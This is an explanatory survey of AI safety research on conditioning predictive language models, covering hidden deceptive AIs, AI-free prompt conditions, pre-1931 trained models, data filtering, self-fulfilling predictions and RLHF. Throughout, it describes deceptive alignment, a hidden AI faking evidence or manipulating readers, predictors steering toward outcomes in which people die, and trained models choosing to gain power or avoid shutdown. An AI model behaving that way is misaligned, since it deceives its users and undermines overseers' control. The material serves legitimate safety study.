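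The condition can be even weaker because the users need only a text. A plan that finds a solution too late for anyone in the predicted world to use would be terrible in reality but good to predict. For the same reason, james.lucassen and evhub see little use in predicting a policy victory or a generation of skilled researchers unless somebody in that world writes down what they learned, perhaps in a manual or a long interview.

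### Using a real source

Details that are already true hardly lower the probability of the condition, so adding present-day details conflicts with this advice less than it seems to. For example, the Alignment Forum and the people who write for it already exist, so naming them makes little difference, but mentioning a grant that nobody has announced does lower the probability.

Naming a real source in a prompt can change a model's output a lot. In the 2023 paper's GPT-3.5 samples, adding "ARC Technical Report" to the title changed the output from general advice to something that looked like an attempt at the problem.

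Hubinger and colleagues interpret this cautiously, because they can't tell whether the text was the model's best attempt at a solution. Both samples were first attempts, with the model set to choose the most likely continuation at each step, so the researchers didn't select them from a larger set. Still, two samples are very few. The researchers had previously used an example with a future date instead of the organisation's name, but removed it when further tests convinced them the effect wasn't clearly real. Whether models believe a stated date is a separate question.

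The request in the improved prompt is also still too large. The Alignment Research Center was a plausible publisher of technical reports, but it was very unlikely to publish a full solution to alignment. Anchoring can specify the kind of document to predict, but it can't make an extraordinary claim plausible.

### A weak prompt and a better one

The two invented prompts below apply this advice to a request made in October 2026. The second concerns probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, here to detect deception.

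| Part | Weak prompt | Better prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Global Alignment Institute, Geneva | AI Alignment Forum |
| Date | 14 March 2041 | 9 March 2027 |
| Authors | The world's leading alignment researchers | Two named people who already publish on probes |
| Title | The Complete Solution to the AI Alignment Problem | Do deception probes still work on a new model? |
| Opening | Every expert who has checked this proof agrees that it is correct. | We trained several probes on one model and tested them on another. Here is what we found and what we would do differently. |

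The source changes from an unknown institute to the forum because the model would have to invent a history for the institute, while its training data probably includes a lot of writing from the forum. The earlier date leaves less time for somebody to build a hidden AI. If the chance of that is 1% a year, the total chance is about 13% by March 2041 but less than 0.5% by March 2027. The new date is still after the model's knowledge cutoff, when its training data ends, so the data contains no record of the real March 2027 that could contradict the prompt.

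A post by real authors with a history of similar work is easier to explain than one by an unnamed group of the world's best researchers. Two people could answer the question in the new title in a few months, and the title leaves the result open. A title like "Probes that detect all deception" would imply a much less likely finding, and would push the model towards whatever could explain that finding.

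The weak opening describes unanimous agreement among experts, probably to rule out errors, but such agreement is rare and a hidden AI could easily fake it. The better opening commits its authors to very little and borrows from Jermyn's idea of asking what researchers would do differently. It leaves out how many probes they trained because the users don't need a particular number.

These changes help because people write modest posts all the time, so the model is much less likely to attribute one to an AI. A hidden AI could still write a modest post on the same subject.

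### Who writes a document with today's date

The better prompt relies on the assumption that its authors are human. Hubinger and colleagues expected this assumption to weaken as AI systems improved, as it had for very strong chess games. The growing amount of AI-written text on the internet also makes it more likely that an AI wrote any given document.

The GPT-3.5 article that ended by crediting an AI writer was only a hint of this. When the researchers asked about the author at the start of the article, the model gave the name "Sophia". The model may have inferred from its own text that the author was an AI, or it may have learned that an author line at the end of an article is typical of AI writing. The researchers could repeat the result on the same day but not later, apparently because the model had changed.

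By 2026, there was much better evidence about the internet itself. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, in snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. The researchers ran the text through AI-writing detectors and corrected the results for errors. They used pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text, to measure how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing, and texts with known authors to measure how often they miss AI writing. They estimate that about 24% of all pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, as did about 33% of English-only pages. The overall share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

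Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages from July 2026. They used the same archive and one of the same detectors, but they reported the share of pages that the detector flagged, without correcting for its errors. Visokay and colleagues argue that such figures carry over the detector's biases, though their own correction is only as good as their estimates of the error rates. Despite the gap, both teams found far less AI text on educational and government sites:

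| Type of site | Corrected estimate, all languages, August 2026 | Uncorrected share, English only, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

This supports anchoring a request to an established institution. However, the figures include old pages, and a prompt dated 2027 is for a new one. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Only about 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and these aren't a random selection, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology for the study. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a higher estimate from the firm Graphite, which examined 55,400 English-language articles and lists and classified about half of those published since early 2025 as mainly AI-generated. American newspapers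 seem closer to the institutional sites in their AI use. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 newspaper articles from summer 2025 that detected AI use in about 9%.

The broad web figures also count people who had an AI edit their own writing, and a human researcher who does this poses no threat. What happens inside AI companies may be more relevant to AI safety research than what happens on the average website.

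According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company counts the lines in its production software that it can attribute to Claude, and considers this measure conservative because its records have gaps and people didn't write all the remaining lines by hand. The share is lower elsewhere. Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of the US Python functions it examined on GitHub, a code-sharing website.

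Anthropic also describes an experiment very close to the work people want from a predictor, in which a group of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The aim was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, designing every experiment themselves. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Even so, a model with information about this work has good reason to treat an AI as a plausible source of an impressive safety result from 2027.

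An AI author may be honest or not very good, so it isn't necessarily a hidden AI. But AI authors add a risk that the earlier calculation ignored. Suppose AIs write half of the good alignment posts in 2027, and one in 200 of those posts is an attempt to manipulate the reader. Then 0.25% of all good posts are manipulative, more than the 0.1% prior used above for a hidden AI. Shortening the horizon or choosing a more modest title would do little to avoid these posts, because they would be an ordinary part of the near future.

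The same development undermines one of Jermyn's precautions. He wanted to avoid predictions in which researchers consult a copy of the model, because the model might then look for self-fulfilling predictions. But a realistic version of the Alignment Forum in 2027 will be full of people who use AI every day. Jermyn saw in 2022 that researchers would want to use such models, and that a future in which they never did was improbable enough to suggest a hidden AI.

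Of his three uses, asking researchers what they wish they had done may hold up best. Anthropic says that people are still better than AI models at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. It tested this by showing Claude models the first part of real research sessions and having another Claude compare the next step they suggested with the human's. At 129 points where the researcher then took a detour, the best model's suggestion won 64% of the time. At 127 points where the researcher chose well, the models won only about 20% of the time. A thoughtful post about research priorities is therefore still more likely to have a human author than a polished set of experiments is, although the best model's win rate at the detours had risen from 51% in five months. Researchers who also want the experiments to have a human author would have to describe a world without advanced AI.

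## The view that the predicted world should contain no advanced AI

Short predictions run in parallel can't replace fifty years of research in which each result builds on the last. Jermyn saw only two ways to get more out of a predictor. People can make the predicted research more productive, or they can make advanced AI less likely for a while so that a longer prediction stays safe. If alignment takes decades of sequential work, researchers need a way to keep advanced AI from appearing during those decades.

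The case for specifying a world without advanced AI is strongest when users make a modest request but set it far in the future. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody builds a hidden AI. A forty-year prediction then has about a 33% chance of containing one, even if the users ask only for whatever researchers publish. A believable title or a real author doesn't reduce this risk, because it comes from the years between now and the predicted date. Specifying that the world has no advanced AI addresses the risk directly. It also makes a human author far more likely, since only humans could do excellent research in a world without capable AI.

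### From an export ban to a two-thousand-year ban

Jermyn's mildest example is a United States ban on exporting machine learning chip designs. American companies design most of these chips and have them made abroad, so a ban would delay production by a few years while they built factories at home. He thought a ban was fairly likely to happen naturally, because the country has a long history of misguided protectionism and could call the chips a national security issue. The delay would have been more useful in 2022 than it is now, because companies would keep the chips they already own, and by 2026 models running on such chips were writing most of Anthropic's new code.

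Hubinger and colleagues list stronger conditions: an AI winter (a period when funding and interest collapse), a steep rise in the price of computing, a diplomatic crisis that damages supply chains, or a natural disaster that destroys chip factories. AI winters have happened before, so another would not be very strange. But a winter only discourages people, so a determined group could keep working. Losing the factories would affect everyone who needs new chips until they were rebuilt.

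Their most extreme suggestion is an all-out nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough AI safety researchers alive to go on working for a long time. They consider such a war "not that unlikely", but the setback, the researchers' survival and their continued work are further requirements, and each makes the scenario less likely. The survivors would also have little computing power for experiments and more urgent things to do, so they might do very little research on AI even in decades without it.

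The longest delay comes from the prompt in *Conditioning Generative Models*. In its invented history, humanity agrees in the year 2000 to ban research into more capable machine learning. Governments treat any chip with more than 10,000 transistors as a controlled substance, and computers run only software that someone has inspected and signed. The world spends 2% of its GDP on alignment. In the year 4000, researchers publish a textbook with proofs, and others spend the next century checking it.

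This allows ample time if the ban lasts. If the ban had a 90% chance of surviving each century, it would have a 12% chance of lasting all twenty centuries. With a 50% chance each century, it would have about a one in a million chance. Neither figure accounts for how unlikely the original agreement was. Jermyn accepted that the world was improbable, and explained that people don't know how to specify a probable world in any detail.

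He also worried that the history might go wrong, for example because two thousand years was too short. He would therefore generate several textbooks from slightly different histories, compare them, and run their proofs through a checker built in our world. These checks should catch mistakes by confused authors, but they offer less protection against a hidden AI, which might put the same subtle flaw into every version. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that people don't know how to formally verify most of the results they would want.

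The proposals give no probabilities for these events, so the values below are invented to illustrate the trade-off between time and probability. Each risk includes both the chance that a hidden AI already exists and has faked the condition, and the chance that somebody builds one in a year the condition doesn't cover. The prior probability of an existing hidden AI is set at 0.1%, and the chance of a new one at 1% for each year not covered.

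| Condition | Probability in natural worlds | Years protected | Risk over 5 years | Risk over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 5% | 33% |
| Export ban | 0.1 | 3 | 3% | 32% |
| AI winter | 0.05 | 10 | 2% | 27% |
| Nuclear war that research survives | 0.01 | 40 | 9% | 9% |
| Two-thousand-year ban | 0.00001 | 2,000 | 99% | 99% |

The export ban hardly affects a forty-year prediction because it covers only three of those years. The war makes the forty-year prediction much safer but the five-year prediction more dangerous, because five years of protection don't make up for such an improbable condition. The two-thousand-year ban fails for both predictions.

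These results depend heavily on the prior. With a prior of 1 in 100,000, conditioning on the war would reduce the forty-year risk to 0.1%, while the risk without any condition would stay at 33%. AI-free conditions therefore suit someone who fears the AI of future decades but is confident that nothing dangerous exists yet.

### Making AI unlikely first

Jermyn hoped to turn a few years' delay into a much longer one by changing what the predicted society wants. In his example, a religion emerges which holds that only the products of human work have dignity. If it became powerful enough, people might give up AI research and work on something like space exploration instead.

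Requesting such a change directly is dangerous because many unlikely shifts in human values, all in the same direction, look like the work of a hidden AI manipulating society. Jermyn's rule was therefore to make advanced AI very unlikely for that period first, and only then add the stranger social changes.

The order in the rule must be the order of events in the predicted world, because Bayes' rule gives the same answer whichever condition the users write first. If the religion spreads in 2030 and the chip ban arrives in 2032, an AI built in 2029 could have caused both. If the ban comes in 2027 and prevents anyone from building such an AI, the religion must have spread because of humans or an AI that existed before the ban.

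Jermyn would use the extra years to explore different futures, starting with very mild conditions and moving forward about a month at a time, to find a likely and entirely human path away from advanced AI rather than impose an invented one. Small steps help the users see where a history starts to look strange, but each condition they impose can still make that history less probable. If they impose one every month and each has a 90% chance of coming true, five years of conditions have a combined probability of about 1 in 550. With a prior of 0.001 for a hidden AI, these conditions alone raise the risk of one to about 36%. The method works only if the model mostly predicts such a path on its own and the users rarely have to intervene.

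### An AI that already exists

The order of events doesn't help if a hidden AI already exists at the start. Such an AI could fake evidence of a trade ban or a ruined chip industry. It could even fake evidence of a war that destroys every data centre, because the predictor sees only reports of the war. Conditioning on a world without advanced AI can therefore rule out only the AIs that somebody would otherwise have built later.

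The probability of extreme AI-free conditions is also easy to misjudge, because people have little experience to base estimates on. If users give the nuclear war in the table a 1% chance but the model gives it 0.01%, the risk is 91% instead of the 9% they would calculate.

In case the condition fails to exclude AI, Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding that experts in the predicted world agree on a relatively safe method for building advanced AI. If the model still predicts an AI author, that author is then more likely to be trustworthy.

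It is hard to know which method to name. If the model assigns some probability to a method working, news reports of its success should raise that probability. But the same reports are evidence of a mistake or manipulation if the model assigns no probability to the method working.

### Why predictors have to be absent too

Hubinger and colleagues want the predicted world to be free of predictors as well as deceptive AI, because predictors can lead to self-fulfilling predictions.

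Training doesn't determine how a model will account for the effects of its own predictions, because its training data contains no case where its prediction changed the outcome, or should have changed it but didn't. Early tests described in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* suggested that GPT-3 predicted how people tend to react to GPT-3's output. A more capable model might do the same but keep only the predictions that would come true. The post describes this as fairly safe, because the predicted world would still resemble the normal one.

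The paper's greater concern is a model that searches directly for a fixed point, meaning a prediction that remains correct after people have read it and reacted. Suppose that announcing a rise in a share price gives a 60% chance of a rise, while announcing a fall gives a 95% chance of a fall. A model that picks the prediction most likely to be correct will announce the fall, even if the price would have risen without an announcement.

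On a larger scale, such a model would favour outcomes that make the world easier to predict, which could include people dying, because living people are harder to predict than dead ones. Its users might refuse to act on a prediction that would lead to an obviously terrible outcome. The model would then have to find a predictable future that looks good to them, but that future might not be good.

One remedy is to score the model only on text that already exists, so that accounting for its own influence does not improve its score. This rules out training on human feedback, and the model may be worse at predicting a future in which everyone uses it.

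Another is to condition on a world where people ignore the predictor's output, but ignoring something so useful would itself suggest a hidden AI.

To make the neglect less suspicious, Hubinger and colleagues propose that users commit in advance to letting a truly random number decide whether they read the output. The users then condition on getting a number that means they ignore it. Chance then explains why nobody reads the output, and a hidden AI can't control the number.

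The flaw is that the users can condition only on observing the number, not on its being random. A hidden AI might have hacked the generator, or tricked people into trusting a fake one. If the prior probability of an AI that can choose the number is 0.1%, conditioning on a one-in-a-thousand draw raises it to 50%, but conditioning on a coin toss raises it only to 0.2%. A coin toss therefore keeps the added risk fairly small, although the users have to discard half of their predictions.

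Assuming that people ignore the model's prediction doesn't remove the influence of other predictors in the world. One of them might expect people to read the prediction and adjust its own output accordingly, so what the first model would have said could still affect events. Models trained in similar ways might also make similar predictions, and a model that noticed this could infer their choices from its own. Hubinger and colleagues therefore conclude that the predicted world should probably contain no powerful AI at all. This condition is harder to meet than excluding only malign AI, and it brings back all the improbability in the table above.

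### Training only on older text

Developers could change a model's prior by training it on text from before anyone could have built an AI, instead of describing a world without AI in the prompt. A model whose data ends in 1930 would assign almost no probability to a hidden AI existing, so its users wouldn't need an improbable condition to rule one out.

A prompt that asks a modern model to imagine a different past contradicts the model's training data. If modern models could disregard what they learned about the real past, they would be more useful, since users could describe almost any history without AI and have the model continue it for a long time. Training only on data from before a cutoff date avoids the contradiction but leaves the model much less to learn from.

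Several groups have now trained such models from scratch. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), trained on 260 billion tokens (short units of text) from before 1931. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe the smaller TypewriterLM, which they trained on 54 billion tokens, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. The University of Zurich's Ranke-4B models have 4 billion parameters and were trained on 80 billion tokens. Their cutoffs are 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, according to daily.dev.

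Keeping later knowledge out has proved difficult. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Misdated documents and modern introductions and footnotes in old books can cause such leaks. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a long-running series that a library had catalogued under the year it began.

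They also asked the models about 1,744 historical events. The version of talkie trained for conversation gave correct information about 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. On a stricter test that also required the right year, TypewriterLM's best version scored 6.2% and 0.1%. The low leakage is encouraging, but a model that recalls so few events from before its cutoff would also recall few later events that had leaked into its training data.

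For this purpose, knowledge of the United Nations is a minor fault. Evidence of computers is more serious, and scanned text can contain it. An earlier model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". A capable predictor could infer from such traces that its data was collected much later than 1875. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that a model might treat its own existence as evidence and skew any history it predicts towards the invention of models like itself.

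The loss of ability is easier to measure. Luo and colleagues tested base models on school science questions (ARC) and on choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday description (HellaSwag). Guessing gets about 25% on each:

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
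| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Talkie has more than eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model trained on modern text, but does only slightly better. Some of its disadvantage comes from the tests. When Luo and colleagues had an AI rewrite some of the HellaSwag questions in the style and setting of an earlier century, Qwen3-4B fell to 54.0%, while talkie scored 52.3%.

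For a cleaner comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a second model on modern web text, using Talkie's design and the same amount of computation. Talkie did about as well as this model on basic language and numbers but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Poor transcription of scanned text probably explains some of the rest. In their experiments, training on ordinary machine transcriptions gave only 30% of the performance that the same computation achieved with human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

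These problems may shrink. In April 2026 the team estimated that it could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But better scans won't add knowledge that nobody had in 1930. Given examples of computer programs, talkie and smaller related models could write only one-line programs or make small changes to the examples. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie describes 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. A predicted world like this has no advanced AI, but nobody in it could explain how to make one safe.

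A later cutoff would be a better compromise. Luo and colleagues cite families of models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, built mainly to test financial forecasts without hindsight. The largest has only 4 billion parameters. Training data up to about 2015 would cover modern computing and early work on AI safety but not today's language models. The prior probability of a hidden AI would be higher than in 1930, though probably still much lower than now.

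### Taking AI out of the training data

Developers could also keep recent text and remove only the parts that make AI seem likely. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they used lists of terms to filter out discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. The filter flagged 9.3% of the data in the main stage of training and 7.9% in a shorter later stage. They replaced the flagged documents with repeats of the remaining ones, so the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount of text.

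The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions, one safe and one that would help an AI gain power or avoid being shut down. Filtering reduced the share of unsafe choices from 45% to 31% on questions drawn from articles and similar sources, and from 40% to 22% on questions drawn from textbooks. After both models were trained further as assistants, the filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven general tests and the unfiltered one averaged 0.49. The largest drop was on a test of handling individual letters, from 0.33 to 0.28.

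Filtering therefore reduced general ability much less than going back to 1930 did. None of the seven tests measured whether the model could still do AI safety research, where the missing text would matter most. The filter also left basic facts about AI in the data, from which a capable predictor might infer the rest. The experiment measured the model's predictions about how an AI assistant would behave, not the probability it assigns to an AI having written a paper with human names on it, so it gives only indirect evidence about the prior for a hidden AI.

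Adding text worked better than removing it. Tice and colleagues left the data unfiltered and added invented documents about AIs behaving well, which made up about 1% of the total. Harmful choices on the article questions fell from 45% to 9%. The average on the general tests fell to 0.45, or to 0.47 when they added the documents only towards the end of training. Adding these documents resembles the backstop of naming a safe method in the condition, since both are meant to make any AI the model predicts a better one.

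Developers could remove only AI-written text from the training data, so that the model still knows about AI. Hubinger and colleagues hope that a model trained this way would know AIs exist but learn never to predict their writing. The filter would have to catch nearly all AI text, because the model would learn from any that remained that such text can appear. Developers would have to rely on imperfect detectors or discard most of the recent text, because so much AI text is already on the web. Even perfect filtering might not remove the influence of a hidden AI, which could persuade people to write what it wanted.

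## The view that prompt plausibility is the wrong thing to work on

Shorter horizons, real authors and settings without advanced AI help only if the model responds to a prompt by inferring what kind of world would contain it. Sceptics doubt that real models do this reliably enough for such details to matter. They also think people can get the same research help more easily by training a model to provide it.

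The most direct version of this criticism is in the comments under *The Case for Predictive Models*, a forum post by Hudson (2024), who co-wrote the 2023 paper. The paper had received little discussion, and most of the people who wrote it had turned to other work, but Hudson thought the arguments for predictors were as strong as ever.

### What Hudson defends

Hudson defends predictors in general and treats conditioning on unlikely worlds as only one way to use them. In a simpler use, a person proposes a plan, the model predicts what would happen, and the person decides whether the result is acceptable. The model only has to forecast better than people do and doesn't need to predict years of scientific progress. The condition is also something the user could actually do, which makes it much easier to explain than a finished solution to alignment.

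In a separate comment, Hudson argued that having a person compare forecasts and choose is safer than giving a system a goal and letting it choose. A system that searches for the best outcome by a stated goal will tend to find outcomes with drawbacks that the goal left out, while a person comparing forecasts doesn't optimize as hard for any one goal. This assumes that the forecasts show what would really happen and not just what a camera would record.

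The main reason to prefer predictors is that they may be less prone to deceptive alignment, in which a model understands that it is in training, cares about what happens afterwards, and pretends to share its developers' goal until they deploy it. Hudson argues that training on prediction works against this in two ways. Accuracy is a simple goal, so the model may fully adopt it before it understands its situation. Developers can also make each prediction independent of the others, so that the model gains nothing later by giving a worse answer now. Hudson claims only that this is the easiest known version of the problem, not that it guarantees safety.

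In another forum exchange, a sceptic questioned the claim about simplicity, arguing that "predict the text that this particular procedure collected" isn't obviously a simpler goal than "get high marks from these particular raters". One of the 2023 paper's authors put the chance that training on text alone would produce a coherent deceptive agent at perhaps 1%, then raised it to 5%. The sceptic also suggested about 5%, but for models able to replace all human experts without further training, which would probably do a lot of reasoning that nobody could see. Their estimates are close, so they mostly disagree about whether anyone will build powerful AI this way.

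Hudson acknowledges a related difficulty. Any agent that chooses actions by their consequences has to predict them, so it contains a predictor. Developers can also turn a predictor into an agent by adding software that proposes actions and scores the predicted results. The first company with a superhuman predictor could therefore have a superhuman agent at about the same time, and Hudson thinks the largest risk for the whole approach may be that the company builds one.

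### The case for ordinary training

A commenter on the post compared the conditioning proposal with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a base model into an assistant. In RLHF, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. The commenter thought conditioning could do better than RLHF only under very demanding assumptions.

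First, the model would have to behave almost exactly as the predictor picture describes, even when it reads something unfamiliar, such as an invented newspaper from 2040. If it behaved like a predictor only on familiar text, the calculations with n and c would describe a system that nobody has.

Users would also need to know which condition their prompt imposes. The critic thought any advantage could come only from this knowledge. People who keep changing a prompt until the output looks better, without understanding why, are selecting for results much as reinforcement learning does.

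Searching over many prompts can be risky even when each prompt is fairly safe. Suppose a team tries 500 plausible prompts, each with a 0.1% chance of producing text from a hidden AI. There is about a 39% chance that at least one output comes from a hidden AI. If such an output always looks the most impressive, the team will choose it whenever it appears. The advice to work down a list of conditions until the output stops improving has the same weakness, although a short list limits the risk.

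The critic doubted that people could learn what condition a prompt imposes, because the same sentence can impose different conditions on two models, as in the example of Hubinger leaving the Bay Area. Users who restricted themselves to conditions they understand would probably also get much worse performance than they would from ordinary training.

The critic also says that a model probably has to understand to some extent that it is an AI to be useful, which conflicts with a prompt that says a human is writing. If the model does detect that an AI is writing, the critic adds, its work might drop to the level of GPT-3.5. The critic doesn't explain the drop, but a predictor trained on a lot of text from weak AI systems could reasonably predict more of the same. This failure wouldn't involve a hidden AI, and the output would be poor rather than dangerous.

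The last objection is about timing. The critic imagined that a future GPT-6, trained to be as useful as possible, could make safety research ten times faster. If people used it only through careful conditioning, it would be less useful, and they might have to wait for GPT-8 to get the same help. Everyone would have to agree to wait, and GPT-8 would be much smarter and therefore more dangerous.

Hudson mostly agreed about the models of the time and agreed that larger models are riskier, but expected companies to build them anyway. Larger models could have problems that the existing ones didn't, such as predicting manipulated observations or influencing events through their own predictions. RLHF would also become riskier, because deceptive alignment would become more likely. Hudson therefore wanted people to study these problems whatever they planned to use predictors for.

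This reply doesn't really answer the critic's GPT-6 example, which came later. Larger models are coming, which is a good reason to study how they predict but no reason to leave a smaller model's abilities unused until then. Suppose the smaller, fully trained model carries a 5% risk of disaster and the larger one a 20% risk. Careful conditioning would have to remove three quarters of the larger model's risk just to match the smaller one, and the research would still arrive later.

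### Prediction without a predicted world

A deeper objection is that a model can predict text very well without representing the world the text came from. The commenter who told Jermyn that no model could simulate the planet was objecting to an extreme version of the idea, but the doubt also applies to modest requests. When a model completes a difficult sum, it probably does some arithmetic, but reconstructing the life of the person who wrote the sum would do little to improve its prediction.

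Hudson considers the possibility that language models are collections of useful shortcuts with no deeper understanding of causes, and so would generalise poorly to new situations. Hudson expects causal understanding to appear before models become dangerous, because it is so useful for prediction. If it never appears, people will have more time to try other approaches.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "simulator", which forum writers had popularised as a name for language models. In *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, ryan_greenblatt (2023) argued that a model's "simulation" doesn't correspond to a single simulation of reality, and that people should just ask what text the model would predict next. Hubinger basically agreed, and said that he and his co-authors had chosen to write about predictors for similar reasons.

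The hidden-AI problem can still arise under this narrower description, since even a rough imitation of a deceptive AI could be dangerous. But a model that can't produce even a rough imitation may also be unable to predict what excellent researchers would write after ten years' work, which is what the users want from it.

The sceptics' case would also be stronger if a model completes a research paper by doing the research, as it completes a sum by doing the arithmetic. The name on the title page would then affect the paper's style and intended quality, but the ideas would come from the model's own reasoning. A more plausible prompt might still improve the work, but it would have less effect on whose ideas the users were reading.

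A commenter under Hudson's post raised a different doubt about the camera. Yann LeCun expects future models that learn from sensory data to predict a compressed representation, because raw images contain too much unpredictable detail. If he is right, people would have to translate the prediction into words, and an honest translation might reveal that someone had hacked the camera. Getting an honest translation would then matter more than choosing a plausible condition.

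### Whether feedback training only selects a condition

The critic did accept that a model might still generalise somewhat like a predictor after reinforcement learning, and that developers could then change the training to make it safer. The strong version of this claim is the RLHF conditioning hypothesis of Hubinger and colleagues, which holds that a model trained on human feedback is still a predictor and behaves as if it had been given a condition, much as it would after a long and careful prompt.

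The mathematics gives some support for this. Developers often reward a model for good answers but penalise it for moving too far from the base model. Let P(x) be the probability that the base model gives to a text x, r(x) the reward for that text, and β the strength of the penalty. The model that achieves the best balance gives each text the probability:

Q(x) = P(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with exp(r(x)/β) acting as the strength of the evidence for each text. If a good answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0, training has the following effect:

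| Penalty (β) | Increase in the odds of a good answer | Final chance if it began at 10% | Final chance if it began at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 23% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 times | 45% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 times | 94% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 times | almost 100% | 96% |

Weakening the penalty acts like changing the condition in a prompt from a mild hint to a very demanding requirement. If the hypothesis is right, training can therefore bring back the problem of improbable requests even if nobody writes an implausible prompt. The reward depends only on the text, so it raises the probability of a good answer by the same factor whether the base model attributes it to a person or to a hidden AI. After heavy training, the model gives almost only rewarded answers, and the proportion from a hidden AI is the same as if the prompt had specified a good answer. With n = 0.999 and c = 0.001,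 that proportion is again about 50%.

However, the formula describes the end point of training, and a real training run may stop well before it. Hudson conceded to a reader that this kind of training approximates a Bayesian update only after enough steps, and that nobody had determined how quickly large language models reach that point. The formula also doesn't describe what happens inside the model. Two systems can give the same answers in training but work differently and behave differently in new situations.

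Hubinger and colleagues suggest several tests of the hypothesis that RLHF only selects a condition. If it is true, the base model should be able to do anything the trained model can do, given the right prompt. That prompt could be a "soft prompt", a set of numbers that developers tune directly in place of words. Finding an ability in the trained model that no prompt could draw out of the base model would count against the hypothesis. So would finding that RLHF had damaged the model's original ability to predict text so badly that a little further training couldn't restore it.

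They also propose looking for signs of agency in a model, such as a desire for money or resistance to being shut down. These signs are harder to interpret, because a pure predictor can describe a character who wants money. They would therefore compare the model with people, since behaviour much more agentic than a human's would be harder to explain as the prediction of a human. One reader of the forum version suggested that a better sign would be predictions that become less accurate in a way that consistently serves some goal.

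### The persona selection model

By 2026, researchers at Anthropic had evidence of roughly this kind. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a view close to the conditioning hypothesis. A base model learns to predict many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Further training refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

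The view explains some odd results. When researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code without telling the user, it also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. The coding examples didn't teach this directly, but a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, so the examples were evidence about the Assistant's character. When the user asked for insecure code in the training examples, the same code no longer had this effect, because the Assistant was just following instructions.

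Studies of models' internals support the same conclusion. Marks and colleagues cite work on a version of GPT-4o that became broadly malicious after narrow training. The internal feature that most strongly controlled the change also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The narrow training seems to have strengthened a type of character that the model had already learned.

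This supports the sceptic's suggestion to work on the training data instead. An implausible or badly explained training example can change the character behind every answer, whereas a prompt's plausibility affects only one. The resulting safety techniques include giving innocent reasons for odd behaviour in training and adding stories about admirable AIs, which is close to what Tice and colleagues tested.

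Marks and colleagues nevertheless call the view that fine-tuning is just conditioning "somewhat too strong", and their coin experiment shows why. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user asks for one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads means a simple probability problem about dice, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text stops just before the result. A good predictor should give heads and tails roughly equal chances, but Claude continued with heads 88% of the time and tails only 1%.

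The researchers repeated this with 50 combinations of tasks and coin sides, using five tasks that Claude likes and five that it dislikes. The trained model consistently favoured the outcome leading to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave each side about 50%. The model was continuing the user's text, so the Assistant's preferences were affecting a prediction about something other than the Assistant.

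This is a serious problem for anyone who wants forecasts from a post-trained model. If the model's preferences can change the predicted result of a coin toss, they may also change a predicted history of AI research. The value of c would then depend partly on what the Assistant likes. A user might think a world where everyone cooperates on safety is likely when the model was favouring a pleasant outcome. But Marks and colleagues didn't test long forecasts, and some of the disliked tasks in their experiment were extremely harmful.

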